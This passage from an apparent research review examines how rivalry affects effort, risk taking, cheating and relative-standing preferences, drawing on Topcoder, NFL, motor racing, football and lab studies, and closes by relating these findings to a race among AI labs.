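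Rivalry seems to encourage a promotion focus. Converse and Reinhard found that thinking about a rival made people more eager, and in *Going for it on fourth down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018), participants reported more promotion focus after coming face to face with a rival. Grad and colleagues attribute this to people seeing contests with rivals as part of a longer story. People who see a contest as part of a legacy may think more about what they would ideally achieve and less about what could go wrong today.

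According to psychologist Tory Higgins's regulatory fit theory, people perform better when the influences on them encourage the same focus, and worse when those influences conflict. For example, if an experimenter tells participants not to lose but offers a bonus to the top quarter, the instruction encourages caution while the bonus encourages ambition, and these call for different approaches.

Grad and colleagues derived three predictions from this. Skilled people tend to be confident and more promotion-focused already, so rivalry should help them. Less skilled people tend to worry more about failing, so rivalry should help them less and might even harm them. Status matters in a similar way. On Topcoder, a coder's name appears in red, yellow or blue depending on his rating, and everyone can see when the colour changes. A coder about to move up should benefit from facing rivals, because both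 the chance of promotion and the rivalry direct his attention to gains. A coder about to drop a colour should do worse, because he is trying to protect what he has.

The researchers counted coders as at risk if an unusually good or bad contest, of a kind that happens about a quarter of the time, would take them across a threshold. In the analysis that included both skill and status, the effect of rivalry varied as follows.

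| Coder | Change in points for one standard deviation more rivalry |
|---|---|
| High skill (one standard deviation above average) | +5.49 |
| Average skill | +1.94 |
| Low skill (one standard deviation below average) | −1.61 |
| Might gain status | +3.60 |
| Might lose status | −4.57 |

The first three rows are for coders with no threshold nearby, and the last two are for coders of average skill. This is why the figure for average skill differs from the overall effect of 4.32 points.

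Rivalry clearly helped skilled coders more than unskilled ones. Whether it harmed the unskilled is less certain, because a loss of 1.61 points is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates behind it. The main test was whether the effect of rivalry changes with skill, not whether the effect is negative for unskilled coders. These "low-skill" coders also came from the upper division, so they were not beginners.

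The result for status loss is stronger and more surprising. Rivalry and the threat of losing status each seem to motivate people, but together they made coders perform worse. With ordinary rivalry, coders who were about to lose status did slightly better than those who were not, by about 2.6 points, which fits with a great deal of research showing that people work hard to avoid losses. With one standard deviation more rivalry, their scores fell to about 2 points below those of equally skilled coders who had ordinary rivalry and no threshold nearby.

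The main analysis did not confirm the prediction about gaining status. The estimate was higher than for coders in the middle of their colour band (3.60 against 1.94), but chance could easily have produced the difference. Grad and colleagues did find the predicted benefit in contests with prize money. This finding offers some support, but it comes from a subset of the data, and the theory did not predict that the benefit would appear only when there was money to win.

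Arousal may be a simpler explanation for some of this. Psychologists have long known that it can help people with tasks they have mastered and hurt them on difficult or unfamiliar ones. If rivals make coders more aroused, they should help skilled coders and hurt weaker ones on the same problems. A coder who is already anxious about losing his colour might become too tense. Kilduff told Science News that the extra arousal from rivalry might not be a good thing in a complex task. The arousal explanation does not require people near a promotion to do especially well, and in the main analysis they didn't. The contest records don't measure arousal or regulatory focus, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

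### Whether the score measures rivalry

Grad and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred rivalry from coders' histories with one another rather than measuring it directly. Random assignment provides good evidence that facing people one has a history with changes performance, but it does not show that a felt rivalry is the reason. Coders who keep meeting the same people may also feel more comfortable among them or find the contest more sociable, and either could improve their results without any wish to beat a particular person.

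The researchers surveyed 43 coders to find out whether they notice their old opponents. Of these, 86% said they pay attention to who is in their room, 92% said they had recognized others there, and 65% said that familiar people gave them more energy or made the contest feel more important. Most (79%) also knew when they were about to change colour. The survey supports the assumption that coders are aware of their history with each other, but the sample is very small compared with the nearly 17,000 coders in the upper division, and people who answer a survey about a contest platform may be unusually attached to it. The 65% figure also concerns familiar people, who may not be rivals.

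During the period for finding errors, coders were slightly more likely to challenge the solutions of people with whom they had a higher rivalry score, even after adjustments for both coders' skill. This result, from about three million pairs, suggests that old opponents stood out to them. They might have challenged these people because they wanted to beat them, or because they had learned what mistakes to expect. Points from challenges did not explain why coders did better in rooms with more rivalry.

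Skill and the risk of losing status were not randomly assigned either, so the evidence about who gains and who loses is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. The status comparison is more reliable than the skill comparison, because coders just above and just below a status threshold have almost the same ability. More and less skilled coders also differ in experience and habits, which could affect how they respond to a rival.

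These coders all worked alone and could not talk during the contest. Grad and colleagues leave open how rivalry affects people who work together. They cite research in which pressure to perform made teams of knowledge workers more engaged and harder-working but narrowed their focus. A team might therefore put more effort into beating a rival and still overlook a better idea.

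## How rivalry affects risk taking

A competitor facing a rival must decide how hard to try, and may also have to choose between a safe move and a gamble. In 1981 Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that people and organizations under threat fall back on familiar, conservative strategies, an idea called threat rigidity. Losing to a rival threatens a competitor's self-worth more than losing to someone else does, so a coach or manager who faces a rival might stick to what he knows.

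Christopher To, Kilduff and colleagues made the opposite prediction in *Going for it on fourth down*. They reasoned that rivalry encourages people to focus on gains (a "promotion focus"), which makes them tolerate more risk. They also expected rivalry to make people physically aroused, which can reduce the careful thinking that might have held them back. They follow the usual definition of risk, in which the riskier of two options with the same average payoff is the one whose outcomes vary more, so choosing it is not in itself a mistake.

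### Gambles in professional football

After a touchdown in American football, a team can kick the ball for one point or try to get it into the end zone again for two. In the seasons that To and colleagues studied, the kick succeeded 98.56% of the time and the two-point attempt 45.68% of the time. The kick was therefore worth about 0.99 points on average and the two-point attempt about 0.91.

The other decision they studied comes on fourth down, a team's last of four attempts to move the ball ten yards. Teams usually kick, either to score a field goal or to send the ball away from their own end. A team can instead "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards. If it succeeds, it keeps the ball and can still score a touchdown. If it fails, the opponent takes over with less distance to cover. Teams went for it on 12.14% of fourth downs and succeeded about half the time.

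The data cover 11,076 decisions after touchdowns and 35,870 fourth downs, from 2,048 National Football League games between 2002 and 2010. To and colleagues measured the rivalry between each pair of teams by checking whether the pair was on the league website's list of the ten greatest rivalries, counting the web pages that Google returned for phrases such as "Jets Patriots rivalry", and asking 56 knowledgeable fans to name the top rivalries. The three measures agreed closely, so the researchers combined them. The combined measure reflects the opinions of sports analysts, fans and the wider public, but not necessarily those of the coaches who made the decisions.

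The researchers compared each team's decisions with its own decisions in other games. They adjusted for both teams' ability, the score, the time left, the week of the season and which team was at home. For fourth downs, they also adjusted for the ball's position and the yards needed. To account for the objective stakes, they adjusted for whether the teams were in the same conference or division and how many division opponents could overtake the team in the standings.

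To and colleagues used the website's list to define rivals and estimated that teams attempted a two-point conversion after 6.67% of touchdowns against a rival and 4.86% against other opponents. On fourth down, they went for it 12.96% of the time against a rival and 12.10% otherwise. These are relative increases of 37% and 7%, but the absolute differences are small, amounting to about one extra two-point attempt in every ten games between rivals and one extra fourth-down attempt in every six or seven, at the average number of decisions per game.

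The result also depends on comparing each team with itself. Without the adjustments for team and year, rivalry had no significant relationship with either kind of gamble. To and colleagues think this is because gambles are much more common in some teams and seasons than in others. That is plausible, but the result would be more secure if it appeared both with and without the adjustments.

Teams attempted more fake field goals against rivals, lining up for a kick and then trying something else. This is hard to reconcile with threat rigidity, which implies that rivalry makes people fall back on familiar moves. However, rivalry had no effect on fourth-down decisions when a team was at least 14 points ahead, a lead that wins 92% of games. Coaches may take chances to beat a rival and then turn cautious once they have a comfortable lead. The same pattern did not appear for two-point attempts.

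### The card game

To and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether rivalry causes risk taking. They ran it at the University of Arizona, whose great rival is Arizona State University. Of the students who completed a screening questionnaire, they invited only the 59% who scored at least 6 out of 7 for both school spirit and rivalry toward Arizona State. The 149 participants came to the laboratory in Arizona clothing, and each met an opponent who was really working with the researchers. The opponent wore a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, the team in Arizona's conference that Arizona fans feel the least rivalry toward. The participant then spent five minutes writing about the relationship between Arizona and the opponent's university.

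In the game that followed, the participant turned over cards from a set of 32 and could stop at any time. Thirty of the cards earned 10 points each, and the other two wiped out all the points from that round. Whoever had more points after five rounds would win an extra dollar. The participant always played first, so nobody was reacting to the opponent's score. In four of the rounds, the researchers secretly arranged for the losing cards to appear only near the very end, so they could see how many cards each person was willing to turn over. In the other round, they made a losing card come up early to avoid suspicion.

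Participants who faced the Arizona State fan turned over an average of 81 cards in the four rounds, compared with 69 for those who faced the Colorado fan, a difference of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The effect was clearer than in football, but the researchers had selected people who felt the rivalry strongly and reminded them of it just before they played.

During the game, participants' average heart rate rose above its resting level by about 8 beats per minute against the rival and 3 against the other opponent. Afterwards, participants rated how well statements such as "I am focused on the success I hope to achieve" described them. Those who had faced a rival reported more promotion focus, but no more or less prevention focus. Heart rate and promotion focus each accounted statistically for part of the effect on risk taking, even when both were included in the same analysis.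 The rival also raised skin conductance, another sign of arousal, but people with higher skin conductance did not turn over more cards.

Random assignment is good evidence that the opponent's identity changed how people played, but the timing of these measurements makes the two paths less certain. Participants answered the questions about promotion focus after playing, so a bold and mostly successful game might have made them think more about success. The heart-rate average also included the game, and turning over a twentieth card with two losing cards still hidden could easily raise someone's pulse.

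The experiment also doesn't separate rivalry from dislike, since Arizona students may have disliked the Arizona State fan more. The accomplice had to know which university he was supposed to support, so he could have behaved a little differently in the two roles. Participants had no personal history with him and had taken on the rivalry as members of a university. That may make the result more relevant to employees, who can also take on their company's rivalries.

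### Were the extra risks bad bets?

A gamble with a slightly lower average payoff can still be the right choice. If a late touchdown leaves a team two points behind, a one-point kick leaves it losing, while a successful two-point attempt ties the game. On fourth down, the better option depends on where the ball is and how many yards the team needs. If facing a rival makes coaches take more risks, it could improve their decisions when they are normally too cautious, but it would lose them points if they normally judge these situations well.

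To and colleagues checked whether risky attempts were more likely to succeed against rivals and found no evidence that they were. This makes it less likely that coaches gambled more because the gambles were better in those games. The result does not show whether the extra gambles were worse than the safe options the coaches gave up. That would require estimating what a kick would have been worth in each case.

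The card game gives a clearer answer, although To and colleagues do not calculate it. Given the odds that participants knew, the expected score for someone who plans to turn over *k* cards is:

*expected points = 10k × [(32 − k)(31 − k)] / (32 × 31)*

The first part is what the cards are worth, and the rest is the chance of missing both losing cards.

| Cards turned over in a round | Chance of missing both losing cards | Expected points |
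|---|---|---|
| 10 (the best plan, tied with 11) | 46.6% | 46.6 |
| 17 (about the average against the ordinary opponent) | 21.2% | 36.0 |
| 20 (about the average against the rival) | 13.3% | 26.6 |

Both groups took far more risk than would have maximized their expected score, and the typical plan of people facing a rival had an expected score about a quarter lower than the other group's. Some of the extra risk may have been sensible, because people who kept turning over cards without losing in the rigged rounds could reasonably have started to doubt the odds. Someone who expected a high score from the opponent might also have gambled more to win the dollar. But the cards and the prize were the same for both groups, so neither can explain the difference between them unless the opponent's identity changed what people expected.

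Competition can lead to bad bets even without rivalry. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes an experimental tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Fewer than 10% of participants followed it in the first rounds of the most competitive version, and most of the others took even more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the researchers reduced the number of contestants or stopped showing them what the winners had done.

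### Crashes and overtaking in motor sport

Studies of motor racing cover more dangerous risks, but most of them measure competitors' rankings rather than how they feel about each other. *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers* (Piezunka, Lee and colleagues, 2018) examined 732 races between 1970 and 2014 and counted 506 collisions between two drivers that ended the race for at least one of them. There were more than 193,000 pairings of drivers across the races, so a given pair had such a collision in about one race in 380.

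The researchers measured how similar two drivers' standing was by comparing their results against everybody else that season. Two drivers who had beaten the same people and lost to the same people scored close to 1, and the most different pair scored 0. The theory was that drivers with similar standing have no clear order between them, so each thinks the other should give way. The former world champion Damon Hill once said, "If I am pushed, I will push back." Before any adjustments, the odds that a pair would ever collide were more than ten times higher for the most similar pairs than for the most different.

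Drivers of similar standing also tend to be near each other on the track, which gives them more chances to collide. Similar standing still predicted collisions after Piezunka and colleagues adjusted for the distance between drivers' starting positions and for differences in championship points, rank, age and experience. But starting positions do not show how long two cars raced side by side, so extra time spent close together could explain some of the remaining effect.

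Another test compared the same two drivers at different times and found that they were more likely to collide when their records were more alike. This rules out the explanation that some pairs contain two aggressive people. It also excludes the effect of any stable rivalry between them, because a grudge that lasts for years would be present at each of those times. The finding is therefore about current standing, and could occur between drivers with no special feelings toward each other.

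The link between standing and collisions was statistically significant in safe weather but not in dangerous weather. Piezunka and colleagues had expected this, because drivers whose lives are in danger should care less about settling who is superior. The comparison is suggestive, though there were presumably fewer races in dangerous weather, which would make an effect harder to detect. In similar comparisons, the link was significant only among drivers close in age, only among stronger drivers and only in the later part of the season.

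*Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) examined the threat of losing rank in American stock-car racing. Between 1990 and 2003, drivers crashed more often when more competitors just below them in the standings were in a position to overtake them. The chance to move up had a weaker effect. The link between threat and crashes is evidence against a simple version of threat rigidity. But this measure of crowding depends only on position in the standings, so it would be unchanged if a different driver with the same number of points moved into the place below. To and colleagues adjusted for a version of crowding in their football study, so crowding of this kind is unlikely to explain their result.

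Economists can explain such behaviour without assuming that competitors have feelings about their opponents. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a tournament in which contestants can improve their immediate performance by risking a large loss. In the model, the number of contestants and their relative standing affect how much risk each one takes.

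*Revving Up or Backing Down* (Hallila, Frankort and Aversa, 2024) examines how a team's position affects the people who work for it. The study covers overtaking in MotoGP, the top motorcycle racing championship, from 2004 to 2020. Riders reach 220 miles per hour with only a leather suit and helmet for protection, and a failed pass can bring down both riders. At the 2016 race in Argentina, Andrea Iannone tried to overtake his teammate Andrea Dovizioso on the last lap, and both fell.

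Hallila and colleagues expected riders to protect their own reputations. They predicted that when other teams threatened to overtake theirs in the championship, riders would pass teammates less often and riders from other teams more often. When their team had a chance to move up, they would pass both more often, because each rider would want credit for the improvement. Hallila (2024) reports in *Essays on intrafirm and interfirm competition* that the results largely supported the theory. The study measures a team's place in the standings, not its relationship with another team, but it suggests that employees adjust how aggressively they compete to their employer's situation, partly to benefit their own careers.

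Of the racing studies, *Difference in Deference* (Durand, Piezunka and Reineke, 2025) comes closest to measuring a relationship between competitors. It analysed 7,122 cases from 2011 to 2019 in which a Formula One driver was about to fall a full lap behind. A driver in this position must let the faster car through, but he has some choice about how quickly. Drivers were slower to give way to opponents with whom they had a rivalry, from racing or from another area, even after adjustments for the difference in status and for the individual drivers and races. This supports the idea that history with an opponent matters separately from rank. It is weaker evidence about risk, because a driver who delays may not be taking one. He might just be waiting for a spot where he would lose less time by moving aside, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, mentions.

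### Risks that fall on other people

*We Take More Risks When We Compete Against Rivals*, a popular summary by Kilduff, To and colleagues of their research, suggests that managers could use rivalry to encourage risk taking in industries that value experimentation and bold moves, such as technology. To and colleagues are more cautious in the journal article, where they warn that rivalry could be destructive in organizations whose priority is to avoid mistakes. They also note that they studied only quick decisions in exciting situations, and that the effect may be weaker when people decide in advance or take longer. People who spend months planning a product have time to calm down, though a promotion focus could presumably last longer than a raised heart rate.

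Athletes also bear most of the risks they take. A football coach who gambles and fails may lose the game, and a student who turns over too many cards loses points. Racing drivers can injure each other, but they have all chosen to race and each is in danger himself. If the result about bad weather is right, that danger helps restrain them. A company's managers may not be restrained in this way, because much of the harm from an unsafe product can fall on customers or on people who never dealt with the company. To and colleagues mention the financial crisis of 2007–08 as a case in which excessive risk taking damaged the firms responsible, but many people who had no say in those firms' decisions also lost their jobs and homes. None of these experiments or sports gave competitors the chance to beat a rival by putting outsiders at risk, so we don't know whether rivalry would make them more willing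 to do it.

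## How rivalry affects cheating and deception

Someone who badly wants to beat a rival may be tempted to break the rules or lie. Research is mixed on whether competition in general makes people less ethical. In a 1978 business simulation, MBA students paid illegal kickbacks more often when they had to compete with one another, as long as the kickbacks helped their results. But in a 1999 study, salespeople who thought their markets were more competitive were less inclined to behave unethically. Kilduff and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that such studies leave it unclear whether the competitors were rivals. They predicted that people would behave less ethically toward a rival than toward another competitor, and tested this with three experiments and data on professional footballers.

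They define unethical behaviour as behaviour outside generally accepted moral norms, such as cheating, lying or stealing, and mostly study acts that harm an opponent or gain an advantage. Their business examples include the "dirty tricks" that British Airways executives admitted to using against Virgin Atlantic. As with Boston Scientific's bid for Guidant, nobody can tell how much of this was due to rivalry.

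### Yellow and red cards

Football referees show a player a yellow card for a moderate offence and a red card, which sends him off, for a serious one. Kilduff and colleagues counted the cards in 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top league, between 2002 and 2009. They treated two teams as rivals if they came from the same city, because distance had best predicted rivalry in their basketball study.

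These local derbies averaged 6.03 yellow cards and 0.50 red cards per match, compared with 4.25 and 0.33 in other matches. Derbies still had about 50% more yellow cards and 90% more red cards after the researchers adjusted for the gap between the teams in the league table, their recent form, the stage of the season, attendance, the final margin and the number of cards the referee usually gave. The results also held when the researchers allowed for each team's general tendency to receive cards and to draw them from opponents.

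The evidence is much firmer for yellow cards than for red cards. Before the adjustments, the difference in red cards was not quite statistically significant. The published statistics also imply that the data contained only about 46 derbies, which would mean about 23 red cards in derbies, compared with about 15 at the usual rate.

It is less clear what the cards measure. Some punish dishonesty, such as diving to fool the referee into giving a foul, while others punish dangerous tackles or taking off a shirt to celebrate a goal. The researchers did not separate these offences. If footballers defend harder against rivals, as basketball players seem to, they will probably mistime more tackles without meaning to cheat.

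Referees may also behave differently in derbies. Kilduff and colleagues think this is unlikely, because leagues train referees to apply consistent standards and promote or demote them based on their performance. But a referee who expects trouble might show a card early to keep control of the match. Adjusting for how many cards he usually gives would not remove this effect, because he would be stricter than usual only in derbies.

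Crowd size does not explain the result. Derbies had larger crowds, but after the adjustments larger crowds went with slightly fewer cards. A derby crowd may well be noisier than an equally large crowd at another match, though, which could excite the players or influence the referee. Attendance figures don't measure how loud or hostile a crowd was, and only 20 matches took place without spectators, too few to determine whether crowds contributed to the result.

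### Lying to an opponent

The experiments measure dishonesty more directly. In the first, at Ohio State, students thought they were playing a short game with someone from Michigan, the rival university, or from Berkeley or Virginia. One option would pay the student 80 cents and the other player 40 cents, and a second option would pay the reverse. Only the student knew which was which. The student sent a message, which could be true or false, saying which option would pay the other player more, and the other player would then choose. The researchers told students that about 80% of people trusted the message.

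Of the 24 students facing someone from Michigan, 12 (50%) lied, compared with 5 of the 41 (12.2%) facing someone from the other two universities. After Kilduff and colleagues adjusted for dislike, perceived tangible stakes and the other university's status, the odds of lying were still about nine times higher against the rival. This estimate is very imprecise because the sample was so small. Based on the published test, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to nearly 80. Students had also answered questions about the other university just before they chose their message, which may have brought the rivalry to mind more than simply meeting someone from Michigan would have.

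In the second experiment, the one with the car dealers, participants sold a piece of equipment to either an old competitor or a newcomer. Each participant already had an offer of $25,000 and was told that the buyer could not find out the amount. A higher sale price would bring a slightly larger bonus. Participants then wrote an opening message to the buyer, and a research assistant who did not know which version each participant had read judged whether the message was deceptive.

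In the third experiment, 243 adults recruited online each thought of a real person they knew. Depending on their group, this person was a rival, a competitor who was not a rival, or an acquaintance. They imagined selling the equipment to this person and wrote an opening message, this time with no chance of a bonus.

| Experiment | Deceived a rival | Deceived another competitor | Deceived an acquaintance |
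|---|---|---|---|
| Students from rival universities (65 people) | 50.0% | 12.2% | – |
| Car dealers with an invented history (88 people) | 56.4% | 32.7% | – |
| Car dealers, with a real person in mind (243 people) | 46.8% | 24.7% | 19.3% |

The first two rows leave out people who suspected that the opponent wasn't real. Including them did not change the conclusions.

In both negotiation experiments, rivalry mainly increased indirect deception. In the third experiment, 16.5% of people gave a rival a false figure for the existing offer, and 14.8% gave one to a non-rival competitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 30.3% misled a rival in some other way, such as by calling the offer very strong or claiming to have several, compared with 9.9% who did so with a non-rival competitor. Sellers often talk like this, and some participants may not have thought of it as lying. In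 the Ohio State game, students could choose only between a true statement and a false one, so they could mislead a rival only by lying outright.

In the third experiment, participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to use tactics such as making promises they couldn't keep or using damaging personal information as leverage. The average was 3.35 against a rival, 2.89 against another competitor and 2.53 against an acquaintance. Even against a rival, the average was on the unwilling side of the scale. Participants were not significantly more deceptive toward ordinary competitors than toward acquaintances, which suggests that competition alone had little effect on honesty in this setting.

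The two negotiation experiments, the second and third, have different weaknesses. In the second, the instructions told participants in the rivalry group that they felt "a good deal of rivalry" toward the buyer, so they may have been acting as they thought a rival should. The third avoids this problem by using real relationships, but rivals and non-rivals could differ in many ways besides rivalry. The instructions suggested that a rival might be someone evenly matched whom the participant had faced many times, and a non-rival someone he had faced only once. Participants may also have disliked their rivals more, and Kilduff and colleagues adjusted for dislike only in the Ohio State experiment.

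### Why rivalry might weaken ethical restraint

Kilduff and colleagues assume that people weigh the benefits of cheating against its costs. Rivalry increases the benefits because more of a person's self-worth and status depends on the result. The person therefore becomes more intent on outperforming the opponent and pays less attention to whether the means are ethical. The researchers call this state, which links rivalry to cheating, a performance orientation. It differs from a promotion focus, because someone can pursue ideals and gains without trying to outdo anybody.

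They measured each part of this chain in the third experiment. The averages, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Measure | Recalled a rival | Recalled another competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-worth depends on doing better than this person | 4.85 | 3.40 |
| Concern about status relative to this person | 4.71 | 3.16 |
| Performance orientation | 4.22 | 3.38 |

The researchers randomly assigned people to recall either a rival or another competitor, so these differences are fairly good evidence that thinking about a rival changes how people describe what is at stake. Those who recalled a rival did not report feeling more threatened, so the results do not support the idea that people cheat rivals because they feel threatened.

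The later links depend on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. When the researchers analyzed all three measures together, only performance orientation accounted for the effect of rivalry on deception and on willingness to use unethical tactics. A further analysis supported the full chain, in which self-worth and status concerns raise performance orientation, which reduces honesty. However, people answered these questions after writing their messages and rating the tactics, so someone who had just decided to mislead an opponent might explain this to himself by saying that he cared a lot about winning.

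The measure of performance orientation also overlaps with what it is supposed to explain. One statement was "I am more concerned about whether I win than how I win", which is close to admitting that ethics come second. The results were similar when Kilduff and colleagues used only the two questions taken from an established scale, which reduces this concern. But people who said they wanted to improve their negotiating skills were also more willing to use unethical tactics, with a correlation of .41. It is hard to see why a wish to learn would make people less ethical. Some participants may have given high ratings to everything, which would make all the links in the chain look stronger than they are.

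A better test would change one of the middle links directly. Kilduff and colleagues suggest letting people affirm their self-worth before they face a rival. If the chain is right, these people should lie less than others who face the same kind of rival without doing so.

### Does a reminder of a rival have the same effect?

In the 2016 experiments, the rival was always the person who would be deceived. *The Spark That Ignites* (Kilduff and Galinsky, 2017) claims more broadly that mere exposure to a rival increases unethical behaviour and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people and put results ahead of morals). If so, people outside the rivalry could be deceived too.

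Kilduff and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in their 2016 paper but didn't test it. They suggested that negotiating with a rival might make someone more focused on winning, and so less honest, in a later negotiation with somebody else.

If mere exposure to a rival is enough to make people less honest, an employee who reads about a rival's new product in the morning might be less honest in an unrelated task that afternoon. This is a much stronger claim than that people lie to their rivals, and it depends on a brief reminder having a lasting effect.

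Psychologists have become sceptical of such effects, usually called priming, because many have not held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. In a well-known 1979 study, people exposed to hostile words later saw an ambiguous person as more hostile. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) repeated the study in several laboratories. It found a tiny effect in the expected direction on one outcome. On the other, people who had seen mostly hostile sentences rated ambiguous behaviour as 0.08 points less hostile, a difference that was not statistically significant. The report concluded that current methods do not produce an effect that researchers can routinely detect.

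Thinking about a real rival is more personal than reading hostile sentences, so this failure does not refute the rivalry research. It also has little bearing on the experiment in which people recalled a rival and then imagined negotiating with him, because they were responding to the imagined opponent and the memory did not have to influence an unrelated task. The failure casts more doubt on the claim about mere exposure.

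*Relative Stability of Dark Triad Traits*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Ottawa, found that briefly engaging with fictitious social situations did not significantly change people's levels of narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The thesis suggests that longer and deeper exposure might be necessary. The situations did not test rivalry, but the result is another reason to be cautious about claiming that a short exercise can shift a trait like Machiavellianism.

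There is no known independent replication of the 2016 or 2017 rivalry experiments, though one may exist. The 2016 experiments had consistent results, but the same team designed them all, and two were small. The results from the second experiment and from Ohio State after adjustment would both have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if just a few people had behaved differently. A larger experiment by another team, with the analysis fixed in advance, would provide more useful evidence than further examples of rivals behaving badly.

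### Insults between competitors

Competitors may become rivals much faster by insulting each other than by competing repeatedly. *Trash-talking* (Yip, Schweitzer and Nurmohamed, 2018) examined the boasts and insults that competitors make before or during a contest. Business leaders trash-talk too. Dan Akerson, then head of General Motors, said Mercedes called one of its cars the C-Class "because it is very average".

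In their first experiment, 178 students chatted online with another student and learned that they would compete for a dollar. Some then received neutral messages that they thought came from their opponent, while others received messages that included taunts such as "i'm going to beat you so bad". The students had two minutes to move sliders on a screen to exact positions. The taunted students completed an average of 5.57 sliders, compared with 4.15 for the others. They also rated their opponent as more of a rival (4.43 versus 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 7).

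These students had no history of competing with each other, so the result supports the idea that one powerful experience can produce rivalry almost at once. But they rated the rivalry after the task, and those who had just been taunted may have used "rival" to mean someone they were angry with. Felt rivalry also accounted for only about 0.3 of the 1.4 extra sliders, so most of the effect on effort may have come from something else.

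In a later experiment, Yip and colleagues found that people were more likely to cheat in a competition when their opponent had sent them an insult rather than a neutral message. They had expected this because insults should make people worry less about harming their opponents and care more about beating them. But anger or a wish to retaliate could produce the same result without rivalry, and people may also feel entitled to cheat someone who has already treated them unfairly. In another experiment, people who had been insulted were willing to give up something of their own to harm the opponent. Either rivalry or a wish to retaliate could explain this too.

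People who insult an opponent may not expect these effects. When Yip and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine sending a taunt or a neutral message, those who imagined the taunt expected the opponent to be less focused but no more motivated. A leader who mocks a competitor to encourage his own staff could therefore unintentionally make the competitor's staff work harder and behave less honestly. But the experiments used crude personal insults sent to one individual, and employees may react less strongly to a joke about their company's products.

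### Breaking rules, deceiving and taking less care

Rivalry might affect some kinds of unethical behaviour differently from others. The football study is mainly about breaking rules, while most of the experiments are about deceiving someone. A competitor can also become less careful without doing either. Suppose a company normally tests a product for six weeks but releases it after two because another company is about to launch a similar one. If no rule requires six weeks and the company is honest about the testing, it has not cheated or deceived anybody, but its customers face a greater risk. An AI lab that openly weakened a voluntary safety commitment could be in the same position.

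None of these studies measured that kind of behaviour. Kilduff and colleagues' proposed explanation would predict it, because a manager who cares more about winning than about how he wins should be more willing to shorten the tests. But in their experiments the person who lost out was the rival, and people may think it acceptable to treat a rival in ways they would never treat a customer.

The dishonest acts in these studies were also private decisions by individuals. Kilduff and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on organizations, such as whether companies with strong rivals commit more accounting fraud. How careful a company is usually depends on several people, who may not all feel the rivalry equally and some of whom have the job of objecting. Researchers could begin by telling managers that either an old rival or an equally threatening newcomer is about to launch a product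 first, then asking how much testing they would require before releasing their own.

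## Caring about relative standing, and what it does to a race for AI

A manager who releases a product early to beat a rival may earn less than he would have by waiting. That is a mistake if he cares only about profit, but he may have got what he wanted if he also cares about relative standing and would give up some profit to widen his lead over a particular competitor. Researchers have tested how often people make this kind of sacrifice, mostly in experiments about money, but in a race to build AI, a team might sacrifice safety instead.

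### Putting a weight on a competitor's result

The choice that Garcia and colleagues describe, between $500 each and $600 against a competitor's $800, shows how the preference works. Suppose a person values each deal by subtracting some fraction of the competitor's money from his own:

*value = own result − w × competitor's result*

The weight *w* is 0 for someone who cares only about his own money and 1 for someone who cares only about the gap between the two.

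| Weight on the competitor's result (*w*) | Value of $500 each | Value of $600 against $800 | Better deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 600 | $600 against $800 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 440 | $600 against $800 |
| 1/3 | 333 | 333 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 250 | 200 | $500 each |
| 1 | 0 | −200 | $500 each |

The equal deal costs the person $100 and keeps $300 from the competitor, so it is the better deal for anyone whose weight is above one-third. Someone who likes equal pay would also choose it, so this choice alone can't show that a person wants to hold the competitor back.

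In these terms, rivalry would mean a higher weight for one opponent than for others who pose the same threat.

### Games in which it costs money to win

David Messick and Warren Thorngate published an experiment in 1967 on whether people try to win when winning costs them money. Armstrong and Collopy (1996), who describe it in *Competitor Orientation*, give these payoffs in points:

| | Other player chooses black | Other player chooses red |
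|---|---|---|
| You choose black | 8 each | 1 for you, 2 for the other |
| You choose red | 2 for you, 1 for the other | 5 each |

Messick and Thorngate told participants to earn as much as they could and paid them according to their points. When people saw only their own earnings, about one-third chose red. When they also saw the other player's earnings, they chose red in almost 90% of their last 20 decisions.

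A player can finish a round ahead only by choosing red, and a player who chooses red can never finish behind. But red also pays more than black if the other player chooses red. With these payoffs, a player who cares only about money should choose red if she thinks the other player has less than a 40% chance of choosing black. A few people who wanted to win could therefore have led everybody else to choose red in self-defence. The experiment is good evidence that seeing another person's score changes how people play, but it can't show how many of them wanted to win.

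An earlier game, which Alvin Scodel and colleagues tested in 1959, mostly avoids this problem. If the other player chose black, a player earned 3 points with either colour. If the other player chose red, black earned 1 point and red earned nothing. Red therefore never earned a player more than black did, but it could leave the other player with less. In 20 of the 22 pairs, the players chose red together more often than they chose black together. Since each pair played many rounds, some people may have chosen red to punish the other player for an earlier red.

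People may care more about relative standing when they are losing. In *Effects of Strategically Induced Inferiority Risk and Superiority Deprivation on Relative Gain* (1982), 30 people played 100 rounds of a similar game against a simulated partner. The partner's strategy put half of them behind and half ahead. Those behind tried significantly harder to improve their relative score, at the expense of their own earnings.

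### Managers who could see a competitor's profits

Armstrong and Collopy tested whether business people would make the same sacrifice. They asked 1,016 participants, mostly MBA students, to imagine being the marketing manager of a company called Big Guys and to set a price for a new product. A high price would earn Big Guys $80 million over five years, and a low price would earn it $40 million. One group saw only these figures. The rest also saw one of two versions of what a competitor, Other Guys, would earn.

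| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Big Guys | $40 million | $80 million |
| Other Guys, "harm" version | −$100 million | $40 million |
| Other Guys, "beat" version | $20 million | $160 million |

Six professors of economics and finance agreed that the high price would maximize profits in both versions. Among people who saw only their own profits, 14% chose the low price, compared with 34% in the harm version and 60% in the beat version.

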